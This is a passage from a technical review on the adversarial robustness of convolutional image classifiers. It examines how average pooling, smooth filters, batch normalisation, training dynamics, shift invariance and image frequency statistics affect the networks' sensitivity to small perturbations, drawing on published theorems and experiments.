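In the first task the filters move one position at a time, and each layer blurs the active pixels a little more. The width A of the blurred spot grows only as √k. The spot's squared norm falls like 1/A, because the same total is spread over more positions. Rectified noise keeps its positive mean, so the theory predicts that G grows like A here too, while D falls like 1/A² and R like 1/A³. Ordinary noise would average out at the same rate as the squared norm, leaving G constant. In an untrained network, neither D nor G should change with depth.

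Tomasini and colleagues tested the predictions on simple networks with 1,000 channels per layer. For the second task they used seven layers, a filter size of 2, images of 128 pixels and patches of 32. In trained networks, the measured sensitivities followed the predicted slopes through most of the layers, while in untrained networks they stayed roughly flat. Replacing all the filters in a layer with their average hardly changed the curves in the earlier layers. Training changed the average first-layer filter from (−0.056, −0.029) to (0.383, 0.374). The filters were no longer clearly positive from the fifth layer on, where one value already covers a whole patch of 32 pixels and further averaging would discard the information needed for the answer.

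The first task is a less independent test of the prediction. With ordinary Gaussian noise, G did not yet follow the predicted law in these 12-layer networks, so the researchers added noise that had already passed through a ReLU. This confirms what happens to rectified noise in later layers but does not test the rectification itself. The researchers also trained the networks for both tasks with a penalty on large weights, which favours evenly spread filters.

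Tomasini and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit in applying their explanation to adversarial robustness. They studied typical perturbations, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one. The mechanism also doesn't directly explain a larger input gradient. Noise accumulates in this way because it switches on ReLUs that were off, but the gradient describes changes too small to switch any ReLU. The network responds linearly to such changes, so positive and negative noise cancel as usual.

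However, an attacker doesn't need the ReLUs to make small changes add up. Under an l-infinity limit of ε, the attacker can raise every input by ε, and if the F weights are equal and positive, the combined effect is proportional to F. The other half of the finding, that the filters have become smooth, is therefore what matters for the gradient.

### Could smooth filters undo the damping?

None of these papers connects smooth filters to the gradient excess reported in 2019. The following calculation suggests how they could be connected, but this is a hypothesis.

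On the backward pass, average pooling gives every value in a window the same derivative. The convolution below then computes, for each of its inputs, a sum of the derivatives around that position, weighted by the filter. With a 3 by 3 filter, if all nine derivatives are equal, the result is that derivative times the sum of the filter's weights. A random filter of unit norm has weights of typical size ⅓ with mixed signs, which add up to about 1. A uniform filter of unit norm has nine weights of exactly ⅓, which add up to 3. Since 2 by 2 pooling halves the l2 norm of the gradient, pooling and a uniform filter together would multiply the norm by 1.5.

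Equal weights are strongly correlated, which violates assumption H5 of the gradient theorem. Filters can also be partly smooth. If a share s of a filter's squared norm lies in the constant pattern, the gain is 3√s. For random filters, s averages 1/9 (about 11%), which gives a gain of 1. If the gradient reaching each layer were perfectly even, raising s from 11% to 24% would increase the gradient by 47% per layer, which compounds to about a tenfold increase over six layers.

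The gradient is not perfectly even, because a 3 by 3 patch is larger than a 2 by 2 window. Wherever it lies, it covers four values of one window, two each of two others and one of a fourth. If the derivatives of these windows are unrelated, the gain of a uniform filter is

√(4² + 2² + 2² + 1²) / 3 = 5/3

instead of 3. The same calculation for striding, where only one value in four has a non-zero derivative, allows a comparison. The table gives the factor by which the halving layer and the convolution below it together multiply the l2 norm of the gradient.

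| Filter below the halving layer | With average pooling | With striding | Advantage of pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Uniform, unrelated derivatives in neighbouring windows | 0.83 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Uniform, equal derivatives in all windows | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.1 |

The advantage of pooling nearly disappears when filters are uniform. Over the three halving layers of the 2019 networks, an eightfold advantage would shrink to a factor of between 1.4 and 1.7. The remaining advantage estimated from the published vulnerabilities is roughly 1.5. The calculation is too crude to expect such a close match, because real filters are only partly smooth and the estimate of 1.5 is uncertain.

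The ReLUs between the convolution and the pooling layer weaken the argument. They set some derivatives to zero, so the gradient that reaches the filter is no longer constant within a window. If half the ReLUs were active, independently of one another, the advantage of a uniform filter over a random one would fall from 3 to about 2.2, even if the derivatives were otherwise equal. Smooth filters tend to activate neighbouring ReLUs together, which would keep the figure closer to 3.

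Channel mixing also makes the comparison less certain. Each input channel sums gradients from all 64 output channels. If their signs are random, the sum grows by the same factor for smooth and random filters, and the comparison still holds. But training coordinates the channels, as the shuffling experiment showed, so positive and negative filters could systematically cancel each other's contributions. The calculation also covers only the convolution directly below each halving layer. The next convolution down would receive a fairly smooth gradient in strided networks too and could amplify it, yet Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw a tenfold increase only with average pooling.

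A researcher could test this directly by measuring the norm of the gradient above and below every convolution in trained pooled and strided networks. They would then shuffle the nine weights within each filter and measure again, holding the ReLU pattern and the incoming gradient fixed. Shuffling destroys the smoothness of the filters without changing the size of their weights. If the excess in gradient norm disappeared in pooled networks and changed little in strided ones, smooth filters would be the main cause.

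### How batch normalisation can cancel the damping

Batch normalisation can offset pooling's damping of the gradient. When pooling reduces the spread of a channel's values, the next normalisation layer divides by a smaller number, which enlarges the gradient again.

Suppose the values of a feature map have a standard deviation of 2, and the next convolution passes them unchanged to a normalisation layer. With striding, the normalisation layer divides by 2, so the derivative of its output with respect to the one value that striding keeps is 0.5. With 2 by 2 average pooling, the divisor and the derivative depend on how similar the four values in a window are.

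| Halving layer and values | Standard deviation afterwards | Derivative for each value | l2 norm of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striding | 2 | 0.5 for one value | 0.5 |
| Average of four unrelated values | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Average of four values with correlation 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Average of four equal values | 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

In general, the advantage of pooling that survives normalisation is a factor of

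√(1 + (a − 1)ρ)

where ρ is now the correlation between values in the same window.

Smooth filters make neighbouring values more alike, which raises ρ and reduces how much normalisation cancels. But by the calculation in the previous section, they also amplify the gradient below the pooling layer. The net effect can be calculated exactly for a stack of linear layers that ends in normalisation, when the input images are pure noise and every pixel has standard deviation σ. The normalised output has standard deviation 1. The output of a linear function on such images has a standard deviation of σ times the norm of its gradient, so that norm must be 1/σ, with or without pooling and whatever the filters look like. In this simplified linear setting, average pooling can lower the gradient of a normalised output only to the extent that images are smoother than noise.

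The 2019 networks differ from this description because they contain ReLUs and apply normalisation after only some of their pooling layers. If the normalisation layers were already dividing by the true spread when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the initial gradients, the cancellation was present from the start and can explain a later increase only through changes in ρ.

### Larger logits and steeper boundaries

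No normalisation follows the final linear layer, so training can enlarge the logits by enlarging that layer's weights. Multiplying the layer's weights and biases by ten multiplies the logits and their gradients by ten but leaves the decision boundary unchanged, as with the linear classifier described earlier.

Once a network classifies its training images correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the logits, which increases their gradients without changing the predicted classes. Some of the tenfold gradient growth may therefore not have reduced robustness, which would help explain why the pooled networks of 2019 were still the least vulnerable.

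Scaling can't fully explain the loss of robustness, because the noise sensitivity G, which scaling doesn't affect, also rises as networks learn from more data. Petrini and colleagues suggest that accurate networks need steep slopes near the decision boundary. They illustrate this with a simple model in which the label depends on only one coordinate of the input. Consider two training points with different labels that differ by 0.1 in that coordinate and lie 5 apart overall. A network that responds to all the coordinates can change its output from −1 to +1 over the full distance, with an average slope of 0.4. A network that has learned to ignore the irrelevant coordinates must make the same change over a distance of 0.1, which requires an average slope of 20.

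The second network learns the steep slope from a few such pairs and applies it along the entire boundary, which makes it both more accurate and more sensitive to noise. If image classifiers learn to ignore deformations in a similar way, part of the growth in their gradients comes from learning the task well. Average pooling would not prevent this growth, because the layers around the pooling can produce whatever slope is needed to fit the labels. Petrini and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and did not test it by measuring slopes at the boundaries of image classifiers.

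### Networks whose spatial filters stay random

If learned filters make trained networks fragile, networks that never learn their filters should be more robust. Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) partly tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*. They split each convolution into two steps. The first applies each filter to small neighbourhoods in a single channel. The second, a 1 by 1 convolution, mixes the channels at each position separately. They trained the mixing but left the filters of the first step at their random initial values.

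Networks with random spatial filters and trained mixing were only slightly less accurate than fully trained ones on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the gap closed as the networks got wider. Training the spatial filters and freezing the mixing worked far worse. On CIFAR-10, residual networks with random spatial filters were clearly more accurate than fully trained ones under attacks that could change each value by 1/255. This advantage disappeared after both kinds went through adversarial training.

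Cazenavette and colleagues then blurred the random filters in ConvMixers before training. These networks keep their feature maps at one size throughout and use larger, 8 by 8 filters. Blurring increased accuracy under the strongest attack by more than 25% in relative terms without reducing ordinary accuracy. Learned filters are also smooth, but they were less robust than random ones. The researchers concluded that smoothness does not make learned filters fragile, and suggested other causes, such as reliance on statistical shortcuts in the data.

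This result is evidence against any simple claim that smooth filters harm robustness, but it is compatible with the hypothesis that they cancel the advantage of average pooling. A blurred filter suppresses rapidly varying perturbations, much as a pooling layer does, and preserves the broad features of the image. Pooling would therefore add less robustness to a network whose filters are already smooth. Training could narrow the gap between pooled and strided networks if strided networks learn some of the averaging and pooled networks compensate for having too much. The experiment could not show whether blurring changes the effect of pooling, because ConvMixers have no pooling between their layers.

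The filters of such networks may also be less random than they seem. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, proved that a spatial convolution followed by a 1 by 1 convolution is equivalent to a single convolution whose filters are weighted sums of the original ones. A 3 by 3 filter has nine weights, so nine random filters are almost certainly enough to build any other. The residual networks of Cazenavette and colleagues have exactly nine random filters per input channel. Unless a nonlinearity separates the two convolutions, these networks can represent every filter that an ordinary convolution can learn. In that case, freezing the spatial filters changes how training proceeds and which solution it tends to reach, but doesn't rule out any solution.

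Gavrikov and Keuper replaced each convolution in a 20-layer residual network with a spatial convolution followed by a 1 by 1 convolution, with nothing between them, and varied the number of spatial filters. With 128 times the usual number of filters, the network with frozen random spatial filters reached 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 91.6% for the ordinary network, and was more robust. When they trained the spatial filters as well, accuracy and robustness were lower than with frozen filters, although the trainable network could have represented the same functions.

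Freezing helped only with a very large number of filters. Even with 16 or 32 times as many as usual, the frozen networks were slightly less robust than the ordinary network, though about as accurate on unperturbed images. Random spatial filters alone therefore do not make a network robust.

The attacks in both studies were weak. Gavrikov and Keuper used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, with a perturbation limit of 1/255. They describe the gains as mostly academic and doubt that the gains would hold against an attacker with a larger budget. Cazenavette and colleagues used the same method and a two-step PGD attack, because more steps made the attack too strong for useful comparisons. This suggests that a standard attack would have fooled nearly all the networks on most images. A single-step attack can also fail because the gradient changes direction along the way. Neither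 study compared average pooling with striding, so it is unknown whether pooling would keep more of its initial advantage in a network whose combined filters stayed random.

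## How the training data and the learning rule shape vulnerability

Whereas freezing a network's spatial filters restricts only those filters, lazy training keeps every weight close to its initial value. A very wide network can still fit its training data this way, because tiny changes in thousands of weights add up to a large enough change in the output. If lazily trained networks were robust, that would suggest that ordinary networks are vulnerable because their weights move so far.

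### Vulnerability when the weights barely move

Lazily trained networks turn out to be vulnerable too, at least when they have two layers. Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, studied fully connected networks of the form

f(x) = (1/√m) · sum over the m hidden neurons of a_s · ReLU(w_s · x)

whose class is the sign of f. Each a_s is fixed at +1 or −1. Each weight vector w_s starts as d independent standard normal numbers, so its length is about √d, and may move by at most C/√m, where C is a constant. With 784 inputs, 1,000 neurons and C = 10, a vector of length 28 may move by 0.32, or about 1%.

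The theorem implies that, for an input of length 1, a single gradient step of order 1/√d very probably changes the sign of f. This holds simultaneously for every network within the permitted distance, whatever data or algorithm produced it, so adversarial training can't help unless it moves the weights further.

The proof needs the same three facts as Daniely and Mehalel's proof for random convolutional networks, but here they must hold even after the weights have moved:

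- The output is at most a constant, because m neurons that each move by C/√m can change it by at most C.
- The gradient has a norm of at least √d/4. Moving the weights changes it directly by at most C. It also switches some ReLUs on or off, but only about √m of the m neurons are close enough to their thresholds for this.
- The gradient hardly changes along the step.

A step of order 1/√d is therefore enough to flip the sign.

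The theorem requires the width m to lie between d^2.4 and an unspecified constant times exp(d^0.24). If the constant were 1, no width would satisfy both limits until d reached about 3 million. For small images, the theorem is therefore better evidence about scaling than about any particular network.

Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using images with 25 to 784 pixels. They stopped training whenever a weight vector reached the limit on how far it could move. Even with this limit, all the networks had a test error below 1%. The perturbation needed to change their answers shrank like 1/√d relative to the image, where d is the number of pixels. The networks needed a larger perturbation when the weights could move further.

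They then used adversarial training on 784-pixel images of length 1, with perturbations of length 0.2. When the weight vectors could move only a little, accuracy under a PGD attack fell to zero. When the weight vectors could move slightly more than 25/√m, training produced networks that resisted the attack completely. With m = 1,000 neurons, 25/√m is 0.79, less than 3% of a weight vector's initial length. So for this very easy task, robust networks existed quite close to the random starting point.

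The theorem doesn't cover convolution or pooling, and a rough scaling argument suggests that pooling would matter. Any network whose output changes by 1 between two images a distance of 1 apart must have a gradient of at least 1 somewhere between them. In the two-layer network with 784 inputs, the random gradient is about 20, so learning hardly changes the total. Averaging over 784 positions would reduce the random gradient to about 0.7, and the learned part would then be at least as large. A pooled network could therefore lose much of its initial protection even if each weight moved very little.

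### What gradient descent selects

When the weights move further, training may not find robust solutions even if they exist. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that this happens in two-layer ReLU networks with trainable weights and biases when the training points have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to each other.

The proof relies on earlier results about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once a network of this kind classifies every training point correctly, further training on the logistic loss makes its weights grow without limit. Their direction, however, settles on one that satisfies the first-order conditions for this problem:

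minimise ½ · ‖θ‖², subject to y_i · f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training point i

where θ contains all the weights and biases and y_i is the label, +1 or −1. Training thus prefers small weights that still produce a sufficient output on every example. In a linear classifier, this preference also maximises the distance to the decision boundary. In a ReLU network it can do the opposite.

Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d training points, each with the value √d in a different coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Half have the label +1 and half −1. Two networks with one hidden neuron per training point both give outputs of exactly +1 or −1:

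| | Network with biases | Network without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron for training point x_j | ReLU(2 · x_j · x / d − 1) | ReLU(x_j · x / d) |
| Size of weights and biases | larger | smaller |
| l2 distance to the boundary | √d / 2 | about √2 |
| The same distance for d = 3,072 | 27.7 | 1.4 |

In the first network, the biases keep every neuron off except the one for the current input, and a small perturbation can't activate the others. In the second, all the other neurons are exactly at their thresholds, so an attacker can slightly activate all d/2 neurons of the opposite class at once, and their contributions add up. The second network is the better solution to the minimisation problem because its weights are smaller and it has no biases.

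By the general theorem, adding or subtracting a single perturbation of order √(d/m) changes the network's answer on all m training points. The same perturbation works against every network, of any width, that training could converge to. A robust network also exists, and changing its answers requires perturbations of order √d.

The theorem covers only small training sets. Even if the training points were exactly perpendicular, it would allow only 1,024 of them in 3,072 dimensions, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, many of them similar. In experiments with random points and labels, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation still worked with up to d^1.5 points in d dimensions. At least 92% of the points were on the margin, meaning their outputs were within 10% of the smallest, and the perturbation changed the network's answers for all of these. Networks with 100 and 8,000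 neurons were almost equally vulnerable.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs. The data form clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and each cluster has one label. With as many training examples as clusters, up to logarithmic factors, gradient flow leads to a network that classifies new examples accurately but that an attacker can fool with a perturbation much smaller than √d. High accuracy on new data therefore doesn't imply robustness, even when the two classes are far apart and a robust network exists.

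This theorem also requires very high dimensions. With 3,072 inputs and exactly perpendicular centres, its conditions allow nine clusters if the noise in each value has a standard deviation of 0.018, but none if the standard deviation is 1.

*Feature Averaging* offers an account of what goes wrong in such networks. According to *Feature Averaging* (2024), gradient descent tends to combine many localised, meaningful features into a single feature that separates the classes but is not robust. The cost is easy to calculate for k clusters with perpendicular centres μ_j of length √d. The merged classifier

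f(x) = sum of y_j · μ_j · x / d

gives +1 or −1 at every centre. Its gradient has a norm of √(k/d), so the boundary is √(d/k) away. With 100 clusters in 3,072 dimensions this is 5.5, compared with 27.7 if a separate neuron with a bias recognises each cluster. The averaging in question combines different features, not neighbouring positions, so a network can do it with or without average pooling.

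None of these theorems covers a pooled network, but a preference for small weights could interact with pooling. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) models an image as a set of patches. A few contain strong features that people recognise easily, such as a cat's ears. Most of the others look like noise to people, such as a patch with a texture blended into the background.

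Suppose that an ear detector responds with 10 in 2 of 64 patches, and a texture detector responds with 0.5 in the other 62. After global average pooling, the ear contributes 0.31 and the texture 0.48. The texture now needs a smaller weight in the final layer to produce the same output, so training might make the network rely on it more. But an attacker who can lower each response by 0.5 would erase the texture and weaken the ear by only 5%. In this invented example, average pooling gives the fragile feature a larger average than the robust one. Whether this happens in trained networks depends on how common such textures are and how well they predict the class.

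### Directions that the training data never use

In other cases, networks are vulnerable because training leaves some weights unchanged. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) studied data that fill only some of the available dimensions, such as images in which two neighbouring pixels always have the same value. The network then gets no training examples in which the two pixels differ.

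In a two-layer network, each update to a neuron's first-layer weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so if all the inputs lie in a subspace, all the updates do too. The part of each weight vector perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial value throughout training. This part does not affect the network's output on the training images, but it does affect the response to perturbations that leave the subspace.

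Let ℓ be the number of unused dimensions, and let k of the m hidden neurons be active. After training with standard initialisation, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data very probably has a norm between

√(kℓ / (2md)) and √(2kℓ / (md)).

Real images lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 153 of 784 do so in MNIST. If CIFAR-10 images lay exactly in those 216 dimensions and half the neurons were active, the part of the gradient perpendicular to them would have a norm between 0.48 and 0.96, compared with about 0.7 for the whole gradient before training.

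They also prove that a single perpendicular direction can change the answer for any image in the subspace. The required perturbation length is proportional to the output and to √(d/ℓ). Unlike the gradient bounds, this proof needs far more unused dimensions than neurons. In the CIFAR-10 example, it would allow at most eight hidden neurons.

Smaller initial weights reduce the perpendicular gradient proportionally. Weight decay also reduces it, by multiplying the unused part of the weights by a constant factor slightly below 1 at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, this part halves about every 14,000 steps. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in three-layer networks, using MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. The smaller initial weights made the networks more robust to unrestricted and perpendicular attacks, but attacks within the data subspace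 worked about as well as before.

The result explains why training may fail to remove a pooled network's vulnerability, but not why training would make its gradients ten times larger. If the gradient kept its random initial value in some directions, a pooled network would keep its initial advantage in those directions. This isn't guaranteed in deeper networks, because a perturbation that passes through the untrained part of the first layer then reaches trained layers, which may amplify it.

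Convolution also leaves fewer directions unused, because a 3 by 3 filter on a colour image has only 27 weights and learns from patches at every position in every image. Some patterns are rare in these patches, but few are absent. Melamed and colleagues leave convolutional networks to future work.

### Shift invariance and the distance between classes

A shift-invariant classifier gives the same answer wherever an object appears in the image. Convolution followed by global average pooling is exactly shift-invariant if the filters move one pixel at a time and the image wraps around at its edges. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that shift invariance can bring the decision boundary much closer to the inputs.

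Their main example has two training images. One is a white dot on a grey background, with a value of 1 in one pixel and 0 elsewhere. The other has −1 in the same pixel. The best linear classifier without shift invariance depends only on that pixel, and both images are at an l2 distance of 1 from its boundary.

A shift-invariant classifier must recognise the white dot at every position. If w contains the classifier's weights, the average score over all d positions is

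(sum of the entries of w) · (sum of the pixels of x) / d

so the classifier can rely only on the sum of the pixels. The best choice gives every pixel the same weight, 1/√d for a vector of length 1. The white dot then scores 1/√d and the black dot −1/√d. The gap between the classes has shrunk from 2 to 2/√d, and each image is only 1/√d from the boundary.

For a 28 by 28 image, this distance is 0.036. The contrast is even greater under an l-infinity limit, where the attacker must change the first classifier's crucial pixel by 1 but can fool the second classifier by darkening every pixel by slightly more than 1/784.

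A neural network doesn't have to be linear, but in this example very wide ones learn linear boundaries. In the lazy regime, an infinitely wide network trained on squared error behaves like kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new image from its similarity to the training images. The similarity function, or kernel, depends on the architecture. For a two-layer fully connected ReLU network it is

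k(z, x) = (1/π) · (2 · z·x · (π − φ) + ‖z‖ · ‖x‖ · sin φ)

where φ is the angle between z and x. With training images x and −x, the prediction depends on k(z, x) − k(z, −x). The sine terms cancel and leave 2 · z·x, so the fully connected network computes

f(z) = z·x / ‖x‖².

For a two-layer convolutional network with global average pooling, the kernel is the average of k over all pairs of patches from the two images. The same subtraction now gives

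f(z) = (sum of the pixels of z) / (sum of the pixels of x).

The first boundary is perpendicular to the training image, while the second depends only on overall brightness. Singla and colleagues also trained ordinary finite networks on the two dots and measured distances close to 1 and 1/√d, as the theory predicts.

Both functions give 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one, but the gradient has a norm of 1 in the fully connected network and √d in the pooled one, or 28 for a 28 by 28 image. Global averaging reduces the gradient by a factor of √d and the contribution of a single dot by a factor of d. To restore an output of 1, training must amplify the dot's contribution by d, which also amplifies the gradient by d and makes it larger than it would be without pooling.

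The gradient that the pooled network needs depends on the image. If x is uniformly bright and has length 1, its pixels add up to √d, and the network needs a gradient of only 1. Averaging preserves the signal in this case, so the network doesn't have to amplify it.

### Shift invariance in real networks

To measure shift invariance in practice, Singla and colleagues used consistency, the percentage of cases in which a network gives the same answer after a random shift. They attacked the networks with PGD under l2 and l-infinity limits. In each of these comparisons, the less consistent networks kept more of their accuracy under strong attacks:

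| Data | More robust networks (consistency) | Less robust networks (consistency) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | fully connected (16–21%) | convolution with global average pooling (100% by design) |
| SVHN | fully connected | residual networks |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet (35%), sparse fully connected (29%) | residual networks (over 75%) |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (78%) | other convolutional networks (over 85%) |
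| ImageNet | two vision transformers (78% and 84%) | two large residual networks (87% and 88%) |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), the networks had similar accuracy before the attack, but on SVHN and CIFAR-10 the more robust networks were less accurate on ordinary images. The ImageNet networks differ in so many ways that a gap of a few percentage points in consistency can't establish a cause. AlexNet was also more robust than VGG networks without batch normalisation, so the absence of normalisation can't be the only explanation for its robustness.

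A more controlled experiment used MNIST and a single convolutional layer with 1,000 filters of 28 by 28 pixels. Without padding, each filter fits the image in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Padding the image by wrapping it around at its edges creates more positions, up to roughly 800, and makes the network more shift-invariant. Consistency under shifts rose from 18% with no padding to 38% with 20 pixels and 98% with 28, and the more invariant networks were less robust.

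These networks pool their responses over all positions, so the experiment also varied the amount of global pooling. Networks with more global pooling were less robust after training, whereas the gradient theorem predicts that more pooling makes untrained networks more robust. This result doesn't contradict the 2019 comparison, which varied only local downsampling, because a local 2 by 2 average discards much less information about position than a global one.

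Shift invariance reduces robustness only in some cases. Singla and colleagues suggest that it does so when it increases the effective dimension of the data, the number of independent directions that the images and all their shifted copies span. They compared two artificial data sets of signals with 2,000 values. In the first, each class consists of n random perpendicular signals, and the shifted copies of a single signal span all 2,000 dimensions. In the second, each class consists of sine and cosine waves. A shifted wave is a combination of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so shifting adds no dimensions. The table gives the average l2 distance to an adversarial example.

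| Data and network | 50 signals per class | 100 signals per class | 200 signals per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signals, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random signals, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The shift-invariant network was about three times less robust on the random signals, but two to three times more robust on the waves.

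Dimension seems to matter mainly because it affects the gap between the classes. In a third data set, Singla and colleagues gave all the signals in a class a shared component, which widens the gap without reducing the dimension. As this component grew from 0 to 0.3, the distance for fully connected networks rose from 0.060 to 0.170 with 200 signals per class, and from 0.106 to 0.181 with 50. At 0.3, the number of dimensions made little difference. They didn't repeat this test with convolutional networks, so the explanation for shift invariance remains tentative.

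### Where natural images have their power

Any real image can also be described as a sum of sine waves, from a constant brightness to patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. The power at a given frequency is the average squared strength of the wave at that frequency. Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, linked this pattern to the sensitivity of trained networks. Since convolutions don't mix frequencies, a linear network amounts to one coefficient per frequency and channel. This coefficient is also the derivative of the output with respect to that wave. In the simplest case, with one layer, squared error and weight decay of strength λ, it is

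unpenalised coefficient · 1 / (1 + λ/τ)

where τ is the variance of the training images at that frequency. If λ is 0.1, the second factor is 0.91 for a frequency with variance 1, but only 0.38 for one with variance 1/16. Weight decay therefore suppresses sensitivity where images vary little. In deeper linear networks, it favours solutions that rely on fewer frequencies.

However, the unpenalised coefficient can be very large where the images have little power. If two classes differ by a faint texture of strength 0.1, the network needs a coefficient of 10 to produce an output of 1. An attacker can imitate this texture with an equally faint perturbation. The trained network's sensitivity to the texture depends on how useful the texture is for the task and how strongly training penalises large weights.

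Godfrey and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Before training, most networks were about equally sensitive to all frequencies. After training on ordinary images, they were most sensitive to low frequencies. When the researchers removed low frequencies from the training images, sensitivity shifted towards middle frequencies. More weight decay brought the networks' sensitivity closer to the statistics of the images. Greater depth did the same in networks with filters as large as the image, but its effect was less clear in VGG networks. The theory's predictions could fail in residual networks.

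Contrary to the theory, networks trained on images without low frequencies remained sensitive to the very lowest ones. In many cases they were more sensitive to them than untrained networks were, so training had amplified directions absent from the training images. Godfrey and colleagues suspect the cause is the nonlinear functions, small filters and pooling, which their theory leaves out. The finding supports the earlier doubt about extending the subspace result to deep networks. Average pooling would offer little protection at these frequencies, since it lets them through.

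Attackers can exploit single frequencies. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) proved that the most sensitive direction of a stack of linear convolutions is a single wave, whose strength can differ between colour channels. For a strided convolution or an average-pooling layer, this direction combines a few waves that become indistinguishable when the layer reduces the resolution. Pooling can therefore change which waves are most harmful, but the most sensitive direction still consists of only a few waves.

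Tsuzuku and Sato added the same wave to every CIFAR-10 image, changing each value by at most 10/255. This changed the answers of four convolutional networks for 51% to 82% of the images, whereas random noise within the same limit did so for 5% to 8%. On ImageNet, a single wave chosen for all four networks changed 35% to 50% of the answers. Those networks were sensitive to low and middle frequencies and relatively resistant to high ones. Fully connected networks mostly lacked this sensitivity to particular frequencies, which suggests that convolution contributes to it as well as the images.

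### When averaging removes the attack, the signal or both

The effect of average pooling on a wave can be calculated exactly. The table shows how much of the wave's strength remains when the wave varies in one direction and the pooling acts directly on the image.

| Length of the wave in pixels | After 2 by 2 averaging | After 8 by 8 averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 71% | 0% |
| 8 | 92% | 0% |
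| 16 | 98% | 64% |
| 32 | 99.5% | 90% |

Pooling removes a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel, and no later layer can restore it. If the classes differ in their broad shapes, this protection is permanent and has almost no downside. A slowly varying perturbation passes through with the image. Training tends to make networks sensitive to low frequencies, so it shifts their weaknesses towards attacks that pooling doesn't stop.

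At intermediate frequencies, averaging weakens both the signal and the attack. If the classes differ by a wave four pixels long, 2 by 2 averaging reduces this difference to 71% of its original size. To restore the original output, the next layer must amplify the difference by a factor of 1.4, and it then amplifies an attack at the same frequency by the same factor. The gradient of the pooling layer is as small as the theorem requires, but the complete network is no more robust than it was without pooling.

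A linear classifier shows when pooling keeps its advantage over striding. If two classes differ by a fixed pattern, the greatest possible distance to the decision boundary is half the l2 norm of the part of that pattern the classifier can use. The next table gives this distance relative to the distance for a classifier that receives the full image.

| Difference between the classes within each 2 by 2 window | With average pooling | With striding |
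|---|---|---|
| The same in all four pixels | 1 | ½ |
| Unrelated in the four pixels | about ½ | about ½ |
| A checkerboard pattern | 0 | ½ |

For fixed outputs of +1 and −1, the gradient norm is the inverse of the distance. A fitted classifier with average pooling therefore needs a smaller gradient than a strided one only if the class difference is smooth. The earlier four-pixel calculation made the same comparison for random classifiers.

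In real networks, convolutions and ReLUs come before the pooling layers and can keep fine details from being averaged away. A checkerboard with the values 1, −1, −1 and 1 averages to zero, but a ReLU turns it into 1, 0, 0 and 1, which averages to ½. A trained network can therefore use such a texture, and an attacker can manipulate it. The earlier a network pools, the less it can preserve texture this way.

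If this account is right, the advantage of average pooling after training should depend on the data set. De Palma and colleagues found that training affected robustness differently on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the network they trained had no average pooling. One could test the account directly by training matched pooled and strided networks on two versions of the same images, one with only low frequencies and one with only high frequencies. The pooled network should keep more of its initial advantage on the low-frequency images, and its gradients should grow more during training on the high-frequency images.

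## Pooling and other architectural choices tested as defences

Swapping one pooling layer for another takes little effort, so even a modest gain in robustness would be worth having. However, researchers often compare architectures after adversarial training, which itself raises robustness. *NERO-Net* (2026), which uses evolutionary search to design robust convolutional networks, notes that this practice makes the architecture's own contribution difficult to isolate, and much of the evidence on pooling has the same problem.

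### Larger feature maps before the final average

Many convolutional networks end by averaging each feature map to one value. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that this final average protects a network better when the map is larger.

Their proposition concerns random perturbations. Suppose that noise changes each of the n values in a feature map by an amount between −1 and 1, independently and with mean zero. The probability that the average moves by γ or more is then at most

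2 · exp(−n · γ² / 2).

With at least 95% probability, the average of a 4 by 4 map changes by less than 0.68 and that of an 8 by 8 map by less than 0.34. The bound for max pooling loosens as the map grows, but it is too weak to prove that max pooling does worse. For maps of four or more values, it only rules out changes greater than 2, and no value can change by more than 1 anyway.

Xu and colleagues therefore also ran a simulation. They fed an all-zero image to random networks with four convolutional layers, added 1,000 samples of uniform noise and recorded how far the pooled values moved. The changes were small after average pooling and shrank as the feature map grew, but after max pooling they increased with the size of the map.

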